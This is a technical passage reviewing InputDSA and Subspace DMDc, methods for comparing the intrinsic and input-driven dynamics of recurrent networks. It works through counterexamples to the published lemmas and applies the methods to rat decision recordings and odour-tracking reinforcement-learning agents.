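input distance = ‖C*B₁ − B₂‖²

Huang and colleagues report that finding C* takes about a millisecond, compared with about a second for the search. The drawback of the shortcut is that directions that respond strongly to input dominate K and therefore the alignment. In their tests with a known rotation, the state distance became biased by about 0.01 per entry at around 30 state variables. Adding the blocks AᵀB, (Aᵀ)²B and so on, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, kept the error near 0.001 per entry up to at least 150 variables. These blocks rotate in the same way as the others. High powers of A can become numerically unstable, so their algorithm stops adding blocks when that happens.

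### Joint and separate scores

The state and input distances above are the "joint" variant because both use the rotation that best aligns K. The "separate" variant, which can lead to a different conclusion, finds the best rotation for each matrix individually. For A, this requires the slower search that DSA uses.

Give two networks the same A = diag(0.9, 0.1), with one slow mode and one fast one. In the first network the odour reaches only the slow mode, B₁ = (1, 0), and in the second only the fast one, B₂ = (0, 1). The first remembers a whiff for many steps and the second forgets it almost at once. With K = [B, AB], the joint distance is 0.64. The other scores depend on the rotation:

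| Rotation | State distance | Input distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best for K (joint) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Best for A, applied to both matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Best for each matrix on its own (separate) | 0 | 0 |

The joint variant rotates the networks until their input matrices match, so the whole difference appears in A, even though the two A matrices are identical. The separate variant shows no difference because it does not measure how the input lines up with the modes. With one input, its input distance compares only the lengths of B₁ and B₂.

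In their simulations, Huang and colleagues mainly report the separate state distance and the joint input distance. They consider these the most interpretable and say that the joint state distance was very similar. In this example, both reported scores would be 0, so they would not distinguish a network that remembers odour from one that doesn't. Reporting the joint distance as well would show the difference.

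The state and input distances also can't be compared with each other directly. Changing the input units so that all input values become 100 times larger divides B by 100 and the input distance by 10,000, but leaves A the same. A larger state distance therefore doesn't show that two networks differ more in memory than in their response to input.

Huang and colleagues offer another option that rotates the inputs too, for cases where the analyst has only a stand-in for the true input. This would be a mistake for artificial agents with known inputs, because the rotation could map the wind input onto the odour input and match a network that responds only to wind with one that responds only to odour.

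### Why only rotations

Any invertible change of coordinates describes a linear system equally well, so restricting C to rotations needs a reason. Huang and colleagues base theirs on the controllability Gramian

W = KKᵀ

which determines how much input is needed to reach a state. Starting from zero, the inputs over T steps take the network to x = Ku, where the list u contains all of them, the latest first. If W is invertible, the smallest sum of squared inputs that reaches x is xᵀW⁻¹x. Control engineers call this sum the energy. A state of size 1 along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ therefore costs 1/λ, so directions with large eigenvalues are easier to reach.

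When they introduce the Gramian, Huang and colleagues write that directions with small eigenvalues are easier to control, but they are harder to control. This is probably a slip, because later in the paper they treat a larger Gramian as a sign of easier control. The sentence doesn't affect the distances, but it does affect how a network's Gramian is interpreted. They also link smaller eigenvalues of A to greater controllability, which is backwards too if B is held fixed. For a single unit with b = 1 and plenty of time, W is 1/(1 − a²). Driving the unit to an activity of 1 takes an input energy of 0.99 if a = 0.1 but only 0.19 if a = 0.9, because a unit whose activity decays slowly can add up many small inputs.

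An invertible change of coordinates S turns the Gramian W into SWSᵀ. For example, recording one unit's activity on a scale ten times finer changes its apparent control energy by a factor of 100. If W is the identity, its eigenvalues stay at 1 only when SSᵀ is also the identity, which makes S a rotation. So only rotations preserve the control energies of every system. The paper's lemma, that no other change can preserve the eigenvalues of a given Gramian, is stronger and false. If W = diag(1, 4), doubling the first variable, halving the second and then swapping them leaves W unchanged. Any invertible change preserves whether inputs can reach every state.

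Rotations also preserve short-lived growth. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) amplifies a disturbance in its second variable about tenfold before it decays, while diag(0.5, 0.4) never amplifies a disturbance. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, and an invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other, so a distance that allowed every such change would be zero for this pair.

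Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) object to rotations on different grounds in *Beyond DSA*. Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being topologically conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if a continuous, reversible relabelling of states turns one system's trajectories into the other's. Godara and colleagues prove that a matching rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. In one experiment, they relabelled the states of a simple contracting system with a smooth, wavy function. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the relabelled system was conjugate to the original.

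Their alternative searches only over alignments that come from a relabelling of states, and its distance stayed below about 0.08. However, they supplied it with a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and their test systems had one state variable and no input. Finding a suitable family for a 64-unit network would be much harder. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) learns a smooth relabelling by aligning the equations of motion instead of trajectories driven by inputs. This is an option when the analyst has a network's equations.

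Conjugacy is too loose a standard for questions about memory, though. The systems x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) are conjugate, because raising the absolute value of x to the power 0.152 and keeping its sign turns the first into the second. A test for conjugacy would therefore treat them as the same, even though their timescales are 1.4 and 9.5 steps. A distance that separates them is more useful.

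A second finding by Godara and colleagues is more worrying for InputDSA. DSA gave misleading distances between identical systems described with different sets of functions. Delay embedding followed by a truncated SVD chooses such a set from each recording, so two recordings of one network under different inputs may yield coordinates that no rotation can align. They did not test InputDSA, but it relies on the same kind of alignment whenever the analyst lifts the state.

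### Memory that no input reaches

Huang and colleagues state in a lemma that the joint distance is zero if and only if two linear systems are the same up to a rotation. A small example contradicts it. Let both networks have B = (1, 0), with

A₁ = diag(0.5, 0.9)

A₂ = diag(0.5, 0.1)

The input reaches only the first mode, so AᵏB is (0.5ᵏ, 0) in both networks and their controllability matrices are identical, however many blocks they have. The joint and input distances are therefore both 0. The state distance is 0.64 because the second mode keeps 90% of its activity per time step in one network and 10% in the other. The transposed blocks change nothing because a diagonal matrix equals its transpose.

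The error lies in one step of the proof. In the notation used here, a zero joint distance gives

(CA₁ − A₂C)B₁ = 0

and the proof concludes that CA₁ = A₂C because B₁ is not zero. But a nonzero matrix can map a nonzero vector to zero, as it does here. The conclusion does follow if the columns of K₁ span the whole state space, which means that inputs can reach every mode. K also has to run one block further than usual, up to AⁿB for n state variables. Otherwise, a one-unit network would have K = b and the comparison would leave out its memory altogether. The appendix uses this longer version.

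An input rarely misses a mode completely, but the joint distance still gives little weight to modes that the input reaches weakly. If the odour in the example also reaches the second mode with a weight of 0.1, the joint distance with K = [B, AB] is at most 0.0064, while the squared entries of K₁ add up to 1.27. The two networks would look nearly identical, even though only one has a mode with a long memory.

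The state distance still contains the missing information, but it is unreliable when inputs fail to reach two or more modes. Let B = (1, 0, 0) in both networks, with A₁ = diag(0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and A₂ = diag(0.5, 0.1, 0.9). Swapping the last two variables makes the networks identical. K contains nothing about those variables, so every rotation of them gives a joint distance of zero, and the state distance depends on which rotation the solver arbitrarily returns. It is 0 if the rotation swaps the variables and 1.28 if it leaves them unchanged.

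The separate state distance avoids this arbitrariness because its search covers the whole of A. It correctly gives 0 for the pair with three variables. For the pair with two, it gives 0.32 instead of 0.64, because the best rotation pairs 0.9 with 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.1. The appendix also contains pseudocode for a different objective, a weighted sum of the mismatches in A and B under one shared rotation:

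α‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖ + (1 − α)‖CB₁ − B₂‖

(The pseudocode also rotates the inputs, which is unnecessary when they are known.) With α strictly between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if the same rotation matches both matrices, so it has the property claimed in the lemma for the joint distance. It detects the difference in both two-mode examples, including the one where odour reaches different modes. Minimising it requires the slower search.

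An unreached mode plays no part in the agent's behaviour if the episode starts from zero and no input excites the mode. In that case, the recording can't determine its eigenvalue either. The mode does matter if the hidden state can start elsewhere, or if the analyst wants to predict the agent's response to a new input.

### The noise floor

Even two fits of the same network will differ, so a distance means little until the analyst knows how large it would be by chance. Small errors add up in a large matrix, and with 50 state variables, A has 2,500 entries. If each entry has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both fits, the expected squared difference before any rotation is 0.5, almost as much as the 0.64 that separated a slow mode from a fast one.

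Huang and colleagues estimate this floor by splitting one network's recording in half, fitting each half and computing the distance between the fits. If the distance between two networks is no larger than the floor, the data give no evidence that they differ. Cutting a longer recording into several segments also shows how much the floor varies.

The split-half floor can be too high because each half contains only half the data, which roughly doubles the squared error from random noise. It can also be too low because some errors affect both halves equally and cancel in the comparison. For example, noise in the recorded input biases both estimates of A in the same direction. Comparing halves also misses errors caused by a difference in input, so fits to the same tanh network in a dense plume and in a sparse one could differ by more than the network's floor.

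With an artificial network, the analyst can measure this last effect by feeding the first network the observations recorded from the second and fitting it again. The distance between the first network's two fits includes the effect of the change in input. A difference between the two networks should exceed both this distance and the split-half floor.

In simulations of partly observed systems, Huang and colleagues found that distances between two halves of one recording were usually far smaller than distances between different systems. The exception was the input distance from plain DMDc, where the two were about equal.

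## Networks observed only in part, 2025

The DMDc input distance failed this check because the recordings left out most of each system's variables. Neuroscientists always have this problem, because even a recording of several hundred neurons covers only a tiny part of the tissue that responds to a stimulus, and the unrecorded neurons pass the stimulus on to the recorded ones a moment later. With an artificial network, the analyst can usually save every variable, but it is easy to omit some by accident. For example, an LSTM carries both hidden values and cell values from step to step, so saving only the hidden values loses half of the state.

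### How hidden variables distort B

Recall the pair of units from the discussion of delay embedding, in which an odour drives a hidden unit and the hidden unit drives a recorded one. Let the hidden unit z now keep more of its activity at each step than the recorded unit x:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + z(t)

z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + u(t)

The odour never acts on x directly, so the true B has a 0 for x and a 1 for z. A DMDc fit to x and u alone gives an answer that depends on how the odour varies. In a long recording, the estimates approach these values:

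| Odour | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from step to step | 0.93 | 0 | 13 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps | 0.91 | 1.08 | 10 |

The first fit misses the odour's effect, as in the earlier example, and the second makes the odour seem to act directly on x. Both timescales are too long, since the units' own timescales are 1.4 and 4.5 steps.

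Adding earlier inputs to the fit improves the predictions but doesn't repair B. The hidden unit's activity is a fading sum of past inputs, so

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t−1) + 0.8u(t−2) + 0.64u(t−3) + ...

The fitted B contains the weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64, although these are powers of 0.8, an eigenvalue of A. If the hidden unit kept 30% of its activity instead of 80%, the weights would be 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The squared difference between the two sets of weights is 0.55, so an input distance would distinguish two systems that receive their input in the same way.

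When earlier measurements are added as well, more than one rule can fit the data exactly. The rule x(t+1) = 1.3x(t) − 0.4x(t−1) + u(t−1) is exact and needs only one input. But if the analyst stacks three measurements and three inputs, infinitely many other rules are exact too. To predict the next value of x, the pseudoinverse gives the measurements weights of 0.83, 0.21 and −0.19, and the inputs weights of 0, 1 and 0.47. The input weight of 0.47 corresponds to no connection in the system. Without input, the pseudoinverse's rule still has the true eigenvalues, 0.8 and 0.5, but it also has a spurious one, −0.47.

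Huang and colleagues derive the general case by dividing the state into recorded variables xₒ and hidden variables xₕ:

xₒ(t+1) = Aₒₒxₒ(t) + Aₒₕxₕ(t) + Bₒu(t)

xₕ(t+1) = Aₕₒxₒ(t) + Aₕₕxₕ(t) + Bₕu(t)

Applying the second equation repeatedly expresses the hidden variables through past measurements and inputs, provided that activity within the hidden part dies out. Substituting the result into the first equation gives

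xₒ(t+1) = Aₒₒxₒ(t) + Bₒu(t) + Σ AₒₕAₕₕⁱ⁻¹[Aₕₒxₒ(t−i) + Bₕu(t−i)]

where the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. (Some time indices in the published derivation are wrong, and this version corrects them.) The input from i steps ago has the coefficient AₒₕAₕₕⁱ⁻¹Bₕ. Only Bₕ describes how the input enters, while the other two factors belong to the intrinsic dynamics. In an account for general readers, Huang and colleagues call these contributions "delayed internal echoes", which DMDc mistakes for direct effects of the input.

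### Using the past to remove noise

The remedy starts by separating the measurements y from the state x:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix C maps the full state x to the measurements y. In the two-unit example, C is (1, 0). The analyst has y and the inputs u but not x, and has to reconstruct x before fitting A and B.

Past data make this possible. In the example, two earlier time steps determine the hidden unit exactly:

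z(t) = 0.64y(t−1) − 0.32y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.8u(t−2)

Takeishi, Kawahara and Yairi (2017), in *Subspace dynamic mode decomposition for stochastic Koopman analysis*, had used past data for another purpose, to remove noise from recordings of systems without input. For example, a variable might keep 90% of its value at each step and receive random disturbances that bring its total variance to 1. If the sensor adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5, least squares gives an eigenvalue of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, because the noise inflates the variance of the current measurement. That noise is uncorrelated with the previous measurement, so dividing the covariance of y(t+1) and y(t−1), which is 0.81, by the covariance of y(t) and y(t−1), which is 0.9, gives the correct eigenvalue of 0.9. Statisticians call this method instrumental variable regression.

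Subspace DMD does the same with matrices, by projecting two future snapshots onto two past ones. Takeishi and colleagues prove that its eigenvalues converge to the correct ones under several assumptions: noise at different times is uncorrelated, a long recording is representative of the system's behaviour, and the chosen measurements evolve linearly on average without depending on measurements outside the set. Plain DMD handles random disturbances to the system itself, but not when there is sensor noise as well.

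### Subspace DMDc step by step

Huang and colleagues extended the idea to systems with inputs and called the result Subspace DMDc. The method uses the 1994 algorithm N4SID, and the analyst can lift the measurements first.

1. Choose a number of past steps p and future steps f. For each moment in the recording, stack the previous p inputs and measurements into one column of a matrix Zₚ. Stack the next f measurements into a column of Y_f, and the next f inputs into a column of U_f.
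2. Remove the effect of future inputs. The future measurements are Y_f = ΓX + HU_f. Here X contains the unknown states, Γ stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, and H contains the responses to inputs that arrive within the window. Regressing Y_f and Zₚ on U_f and keeping only the residuals eliminates HU_f.
3. Regress the remaining future on the remaining past, then multiply the coefficients by the original Zₚ. The result O is a prediction of the future measurements from past data alone, as if no more input arrived, and it approximates ΓX. Noise in the future measurements averages out because the past can't predict it.
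4. Compute the SVD O = USVᵀ and keep the n largest singular values. The estimate of Γ is UₙSₙ^½ and the estimated states are X̂ = Sₙ^½Vₙᵀ.
5. Fit A and B by regressing each estimated state on the one before it and the input in between. This is DMDc with estimated states in place of recorded ones. The top rows of the estimated Γ give C.

The published pseudocode omits the multiplication by Zₚ in step 3. Without it, O would have one column per past value in the stack instead of one per moment, so its SVD would not yield a sequence of states.

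In the two-unit example, O has two nonzero singular values, so the SVD reveals a second variable behind the single recorded one. Step 5 then returns the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8. It also reproduces the response of x to a pulse of odour, which runs 0, 1, 1.3, 1.29 and then fades. The first value is CB, the second is CAB, and so on. CB is 0, which is correct because the odour has no direct effect on x.

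### The scale of the estimated state

The coordinates of the estimated state are arbitrary, because any invertible change to X̂ can be cancelled by a change to Γ. Step 4 fixes them by dividing the singular values equally between X̂ and Γ, which complicates comparisons of B.

If the activity of a system with one state variable is twice as large in a second recording, the singular value doubles, but the estimated state grows only by a factor of √2. Each unit of real activity then corresponds to a smaller estimated state, so the fitted B is smaller by a factor of √2, although the system hasn't changed. A recording four times as long reduces B by the same factor. A stays the same with one state variable, but with several, the coordinates can also change in ways that no rotation will undo.

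Because InputDSA aligns systems only by rotations, it is safest with recordings of equal length and with inputs and activity of similar size. The pulse responses CB, CAB, CA²B and so on don't depend on the coordinates, so they are a useful check when recordings differ.

The conditions on the input that apply to DMDc also apply to Subspace DMDc. Even when they hold, the data contain no information about a hidden variable that never affects the recorded ones, or about a mode that nothing excites. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) describes a test of the second limit on simulated trajectories of 80 steps. DMDc and MOESP, a close relative of N4SID, recovered B and the part of A that governs the directions visible in the experiment, but not the rest of A. Observation noise increased the errors of both methods.

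### Choosing the rank and the delays

The analyst must choose how many state variables to keep (the rank) and how many time steps to stack (the delays). Too few delays can distort the reconstruction and amplify noise, while too many spread the data over unnecessary dimensions. Huang and colleagues recommend trying many combinations and testing each on data excluded from the fit. Because the state has to be inferred, they make the test predictions with a Kalman filter, which corrects the state estimate after each measurement.

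Their first criterion is the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the model's average one-step prediction error by the error of assuming that nothing changes, so a value below 1 means the model predicts better than that baseline.

The second is a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises large models:

AIC = ln(mean squared error) + 2(r² + 1)/N

Here r is the rank and N is the number of test points. With 1,000 test points, the penalty is 0.20 at rank 10 and 0.80 at rank 20. Raising the rank from 10 to 20 is then worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by at least 45%. With 5,000 points, a reduction of 11% is enough. The AIC penalty normally corrects for a model's error being too low on its own training data. Error on held-out data doesn't need this correction, so the penalty probably makes the chosen rank somewhat too small.

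As the rank increases, both criteria typically improve quickly at first and then level off. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the rank where the levelling off begins, then choosing a delay that gives a low prediction error at that rank. They add that a rank slightly above the true number of state variables often gives a better estimate of A.

The exact choice of rank and delay mattered little in the paper's own tests, on systems with 20 variables of which two were observed. Grouping the systems by intrinsic dynamics failed when the rank was far too small, but worked almost perfectly once the rank covered the dominant modes, even if it was still below 20. Grouping by input-driven dynamics hardly depended on rank or delay.

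### Four systems from two A's and two B's

The main test of Subspace DMDc uses simulated systems with known similarities. Huang and colleagues randomly generated two A matrices and two B matrices and combined them into four systems. Systems 1 and 2 share one A, and systems 3 and 4 share the other. Systems 1 and 3 share one B, and systems 2 and 4 share the other. A correct state distance should therefore group system 1 with 2 and system 3 with 4, while a correct input distance should group system 1 with 3 and system 2 with 4.

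Each system has 20 state variables and one input and follows

x(t+1) = A[x(t) + 0.1F tanh(x(t))] + B[u(t) + tanh(u(t))]

where F selects the two recorded variables. The recordings contain these two variables, with a little noise, for 5,000 steps. Huang and colleagues ran each system four times, with a different smoothed random input and starting state each time, which gave 16 recordings to compare. They used 150 delays and a rank of 20 for every method.

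They scored the results with the silhouette score, which measures how well distances separate known groups. For each recording i, let a(i) be its average distance to the others in its own group and b(i) its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is the average over all recordings of

[b(i) − a(i)] / max(a(i), b(i))

If recordings are 0.3 apart within groups and 1 apart between groups, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the groups are no closer within than between. One random set of systems gave these scores:

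| Method | Grouping by A (state distance) | Grouping by B (input distance) |
|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.60 | not available |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The two methods differ most in the input distance, as the derivation predicts. Subspace DMDc recovered the structure in B clearly, while DMDc found little of it. This advantage was consistent across 100 random sets.

The groups can be perfectly separated at a score of about 0.7, so the improvement for the state distance is less dramatic than it looks. Even DMD, which does not use the input, did fairly well. All 16 inputs came from the same random process, so the bias they caused in A was probably similar in every recording and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Recordings with different kinds of input would have been a harder test for DMD.

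The two B matrices were also easier to tell apart than they might be in practice, because Huang and colleagues drew their entries from distributions with different spreads (0.5 and 2). A method could separate them by overall size alone, so the 0.83 is weak evidence that Subspace DMDc recovers the directions in which the input pushes the state. The systems are also close to linear, since the tanh term adds at most 10% to two of the 20 variables and the input's nonlinearity is mild.

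Huang and colleagues then varied the number of state variables from 2 to 1,000 while still recording only two, with 20 random sets for each size. The state scores of all three methods declined gradually as the systems grew, with Subspace DMDc scoring highest. Its input scores stayed high throughout, while DMDc's were never reliable. The smallest systems have no hidden variables, so partial observation can't explain any failure there. The delay embedding is a likelier cause, because it creates redundant rows when the recording already contains the whole state.

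In another test, random disturbances were added to the state itself. Even strong ones barely affected the state scores, but the input scores fell steadily.

### Corrupted and shifted inputs

In a brain, the input is usually as uncertain as the state. Huang and colleagues therefore corrupted the recorded inputs of the four systems in ten ways, including adding noise, smoothing, slow drift and replacing random values with zero. They correlated the resulting distances with those from the true input, and measured the corruption by a signal-to-error ratio:

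variance of the true input / variance of the error in the recorded input

The correlations mostly stayed above 0.75 until the error was about as large as the signal, then declined slowly. The state distances were the most robust and the input distances the least. Distorting the input with 700 random polynomials gave the same ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the delays, which include the input's history, and to the limited rank, which removes noisy directions.

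The ratio is a poor guide to how much information about the input remains. Doubling every input value loses no information, because the fitted B can halve, while setting every value to zero loses all of it, yet both give a ratio of 1. In the masking test, replacing 98% of the values with zero still gave a ratio of 1.01. If distances still agree with the originals after that much masking, the comparison depended little on the input.

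The fitted matrices can also be wrong even when correlations are high, because input noise can shift all 16 fits in a similar way without changing the order of their distances.

Another test shifted the input by up to 20 steps. Huang and colleagues plot the resulting correlations without discussing them, but the direction of the shift should matter. If the input is recorded too early, the model can store it in extra state variables until it takes effect. This requires one variable per input for each step of the shift, and these variables add eigenvalues of zero to A. If the input is recorded too late, its effect precedes it in the data, and the model can use it only to the extent that successive inputs resemble each other.

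### Substitute inputs in the reaching task

For a test on trained networks, Huang and colleagues again used the networks that move a simulated fingertip to random targets. They saved each network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and computed the distances between all 20 versions, first with the true observations as input and then with substitutes. The substitutes were the network's actions, the position and velocity of the fingertip, the target, some combinations of these, and random numbers between 0 and 1. They repeated this for ten training runs.

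Better substitutes for the true input gave more accurate input distances. Of the single substitutes, the actions correlated most strongly with the true input, and actions and positions together reproduced the original input distances well. However, the network's observations already include its last action and information about the fingertip, so the substitute is partly a copy of the true input, which makes the result less impressive.

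The state distances correlated strongly with the originals for every substitute, even the random numbers. Random numbers can't predict anything about the network, so the fitted B should be close to zero and the fit should be nearly the same as one without input. So for these networks, leaving out the input barely changed which versions looked similar in their intrinsic dynamics.

This result could mean that the method works or that the test is flawed. The recurrent weights may have changed so much during training that the input's influence on A was negligible. But a network's behaviour also changes as it learns, which changes the observations it receives. A fit without input would attribute part of that change to A. The fit with the true input might do so too, because four of the twelve inputs are nearly linear functions of the previous hidden state. The two sets of distances could then agree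 because they share an error. Nobody knows the correct distances between these networks, so the "ground truth" in this experiment is only the result with the true input.

Huang and colleagues conclude that even weakly correlated substitutes for the input can make the intrinsic comparison more robust. The result with random numbers undercuts this for the reaching task, since a substitute with no information about the input also did well. A more demanding test would run one network under two very different kinds of input. A fit without the input could then give a large distance between the two runs, as in the earlier example of two identical units under different inputs, and a useful substitute should reduce that distance.

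### Rats making up their minds

Huang and colleagues also applied Subspace DMDc to rat recordings from *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The rats heard randomly timed clicks from the left and right and earned a reward for turning to the side with more clicks. Probes recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and striatum. The random timing helps separate input-driven from intrinsic dynamics because the activity can be observed both in response to clicks and in the gaps between them.

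Luo and colleagues had already fitted a nonlinear model that contained a neural network. They found that the clicks dominated the activity early in a trial and intrinsic dynamics dominated later. They proposed that the switch marks the moment when the rat commits to a choice, and estimated this moment for each trial. The rats' behaviour supported the proposal, since only clicks before the estimated moment influenced the choice.

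Huang and colleagues split the recordings at the moment of commitment and fitted A and B separately to the data before and after it. They used four rats with more than 15 sessions each, reduced the activity to three dimensions, and used the numbers of left and right clicks in each 50-millisecond bin as input. With five delays and a rank of six, both A and B changed significantly after commitment. The intrinsic dynamics became stronger and longer-lasting, and the fitted effect of the clicks became weaker. The controllability energy, which they define as the overall size of KKᵀ, fell by a median of 47.63%, with a standard error of 15.15%.

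Longer-lasting dynamics would normally raise this energy, so the fall probably comes from a smaller B. Because the energy depends on the square of B, a 28% reduction in B would be enough. The scaling in step 4 could produce the same result. If activity after commitment were twice as large overall, the fitted energy would halve even with no change in the system. In the model of Luo and colleagues, activity does start near the origin and move outwards during a trial. The direction of the change is credible because a different model and the rats' behaviour both support it, but the 47.63% figure may partly reflect the size of the activity. Comparing pulse responses before and after commitment would help to settle this.

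Smoothing the data also affects the estimated timescales. Huang and colleagues smoothed the neural activity with a filter 250 milliseconds (five bins) wide, so even an instantaneous response to a click would appear to linger. The smoothing affects both periods, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it makes the absolute timescales hard to interpret.

Plain DMDc did not give similar results, which Huang and colleagues think is almost certainly due to partial observation. The simulations make this plausible. However, the true A and B of a rat's brain are unknown, so the reason to prefer Subspace DMDc here is that its results agree with the earlier study. Subspace DMDc is also not a general replacement for DMDc, since N4SID later failed on fixed random networks, known as reservoirs.

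### A nonlinear model with measured inputs

Subspace DMDc can reconstruct hidden variables, but the dynamics it fits are linear, except for any nonlinearity introduced by lifting. BRAID, the nonlinear model of brain activity and behaviour mentioned earlier, handles both hidden variables and nonlinear dynamics with two recurrent networks. The first estimates the current state from past neural activity and inputs. The second carries this state forward several steps using only new inputs.

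BRAID needs the second network because the rule for estimating a state differs from the rule by which the state evolves. Each new measurement corrects the estimate, so an estimator can predict one step ahead without having learned the intrinsic dynamics. For linear models, the Kalman filter equations convert one rule into the other, but no general conversion exists for nonlinear models. BRAID therefore trains both networks on forecasts several steps ahead, where no new measurements can correct errors.

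In *BRAID*, the main test on real data uses recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets, with the target's location as the input. The table gives the correlation between forecast and actual values 200 milliseconds ahead, for models with 16 state variables:

| Model | Movement | Neural activity |
|---|---|---|
| BRAID | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Linear version of BRAID | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| DPAD (nonlinear, without input) | 0.67 | 0.21 |

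Both the input and the nonlinearity improved the forecasts. The best version used a nonlinear step from the state to the measurements, while the rule for the state could stay linear. For these recordings, a linear A and B may therefore describe the hidden state reasonably well, even if the recorded activity is not a linear function of it. With 64 state variables, the linear version came much closer to the nonlinear one in forecasting neural activity, at 0.38 against 0.41.

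BRAID keeps some of DMDc's limitations. Its forecasting rule adds a function of the state to a function of the input, so it cannot directly represent an input that changes how long the state lasts, as a gate does. Unmeasured inputs can still distort its estimate of the intrinsic dynamics. BRAID is also harder to verify than a linear model, because many nonlinear models can explain the same recording equally well.

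## Odour-tracking agents trained by reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

An experimenter can save an artificial agent's whole network state and everything it receives, so there are no hidden neurons or unknown inputs to infer. Huang and colleagues used this advantage to compare odour-tracking agents that learn to find the source of a smell with agents that never do. They asked whether the two groups differ in their memory or in how they respond to wind and odour. Using InputDSA, they found a difference in the response to input but no significant difference in the intrinsic dynamics. The difference in response is fairly credible, although the agents' different experiences could explain part of it. The result for the intrinsic dynamics is weaker evidence and doesn't show that memory is unimportant.

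### The task and the original agents

The agents fly in a simulated 12-by-10-metre arena. A source releases puffs of odour at random moments, and a wind of 0.5 metres per second carries them while they spread and drift sideways. At each step, an agent chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move, within limits taken from fruit flies. It has 300 steps, or 12 seconds, to reach the source. It earns a large reward for reaching the source and a small one for getting closer, and is penalised for taking too long or straying from the plume.

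Singh and colleagues trained 14 recurrent agents on this task and analysed the five that succeeded most often. They tested the agents in steady wind, in wind that turned once by 45 degrees, in wind that turned about every three seconds, and in a sparse plume with 40% of the usual number of puffs. When the wind turns, the older puffs still mark the plume's earlier path. The agents followed this path, even where it lay at about 45 degrees to the current wind.

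The hidden state of these agents contained several kinds of memory. A linear fit related it closely to a moving average of odour concentration over about 0.3 seconds (R² = 0.91), and less closely to an average of how often the agent had encountered odour over about 1.9 seconds (R² = 0.59). It also reflected the agent's head direction relative to the ground, which the agent never observes directly.

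Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in these networks. While an agent was tracking the plume, its network activity moved through a funnel-shaped region. When the agent was lost and flying in spirals or weaving from side to side, the activity followed a closed loop. This pattern appeared in four of the five agents. The activity took longer to reach the "lost" region after an agent left the plume than the "tracking" region after it entered. This fits the division between A and B, because a whiff of odour changes the state immediately, while the absence of odour may only affect it noticeably as the effects of earlier whiffs fade.

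### Fifteen agents, two groups

Singh also co-wrote the InputDSA paper, which reuses the task, the type of network and the training code. Huang and colleagues trained 15 agents independently and tested each on 200 episodes. They compared the five best agents, which reached the source in 20% to 65% of episodes, with the five worst, which never reached it, and left out the middle five.

They fitted each agent's A and B with Subspace DMDc, the variant for partly observed systems, using 40 delays and a rank of 50 throughout. They chose these settings by prediction error and model size. Forty was the largest number of delays they tried, so a longer window might have predicted better. At the original 25 steps per second, 40 steps cover 1.6 seconds, slightly less than the 1.9-second average in the earlier agents.

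Huang and colleagues also calculated

‖AAᵀ − AᵀA‖²

which is zero if A's modes are at right angles to each other. The value was about 2.5 at the chosen settings. They take this as a sign that disturbances may grow for a while before they decay, which supports aligning the networks only by rotations.

The input distances among the five best agents were significantly smaller than those among the failures, and they clearly separated the two groups. The state distances did not differ significantly between groups, but the ten agents' A matrices may still be dissimilar. If the distances within each group are as large as those between groups, the agents could all have quite different intrinsic dynamics that are unrelated to success.

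Subspace DMDc is a slightly odd choice here. The hidden state and current input completely determine a plain recurrent network's next state, and both were recorded, so plain DMDc should be a natural alternative. When Huang and colleagues tried it on the same agents, they found similar structure in the input-driven dynamics (B) but not in the intrinsic dynamics (A). They don't explain in the text how the intrinsic results differed. The difference in B is more convincing because both methods found it, while any conclusion about A depends on the choice of method.

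### What the singular values of B mean

To find out how the groups' responses differed, Huang and colleagues examined the singular values of B, which measure how strongly the input can push the state in different directions. As u ranges over all unit vectors, Bu traces out an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its semi-axes. The singular values decayed more slowly in the best agents than in the agents that failed, so the smaller ones were closer in size to the largest.

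For example, suppose an agent has two hidden units and receives one wind reading and one odour reading. If wind pushes the state by (1, 0) and odour pushes it by (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1. If both push it by (1, 0), the singular values are 1.41 and 0. In the second case, the state reflects only the sum of the two inputs, so one step later the rest of the network can't separate wind from odour, a distinction that helps with odour tracking.

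The squared singular values add up to 2 in both cases, so a slower decay doesn't mean that the input has a stronger effect overall. In their account for general readers, Huang and colleagues describe the input's effect in successful agents as stronger and more direct, but the rate of decay is evidence only that the effect is spread more evenly across directions.

B has one column for each input, so with wind along two axes and one odour reading, it has at most three nonzero singular values. The comparison in the published algorithm would then involve only three numbers per agent. B could have more columns if Huang and colleagues stacked several past inputs before the fit, but its singular values would then describe the effect of a sequence of inputs instead of a single reading.

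Huang and colleagues changed their explanation of why slower decay helps between versions of the paper. In the October 2025 preprint, they suggest that it lets agents use recent information better when choosing later actions, which requires the network to retain that information. In the conference version, they suggest that the input can control each dimension of the state directly instead of through other dimensions. They tested neither explanation.

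### Are all successful agents alike?

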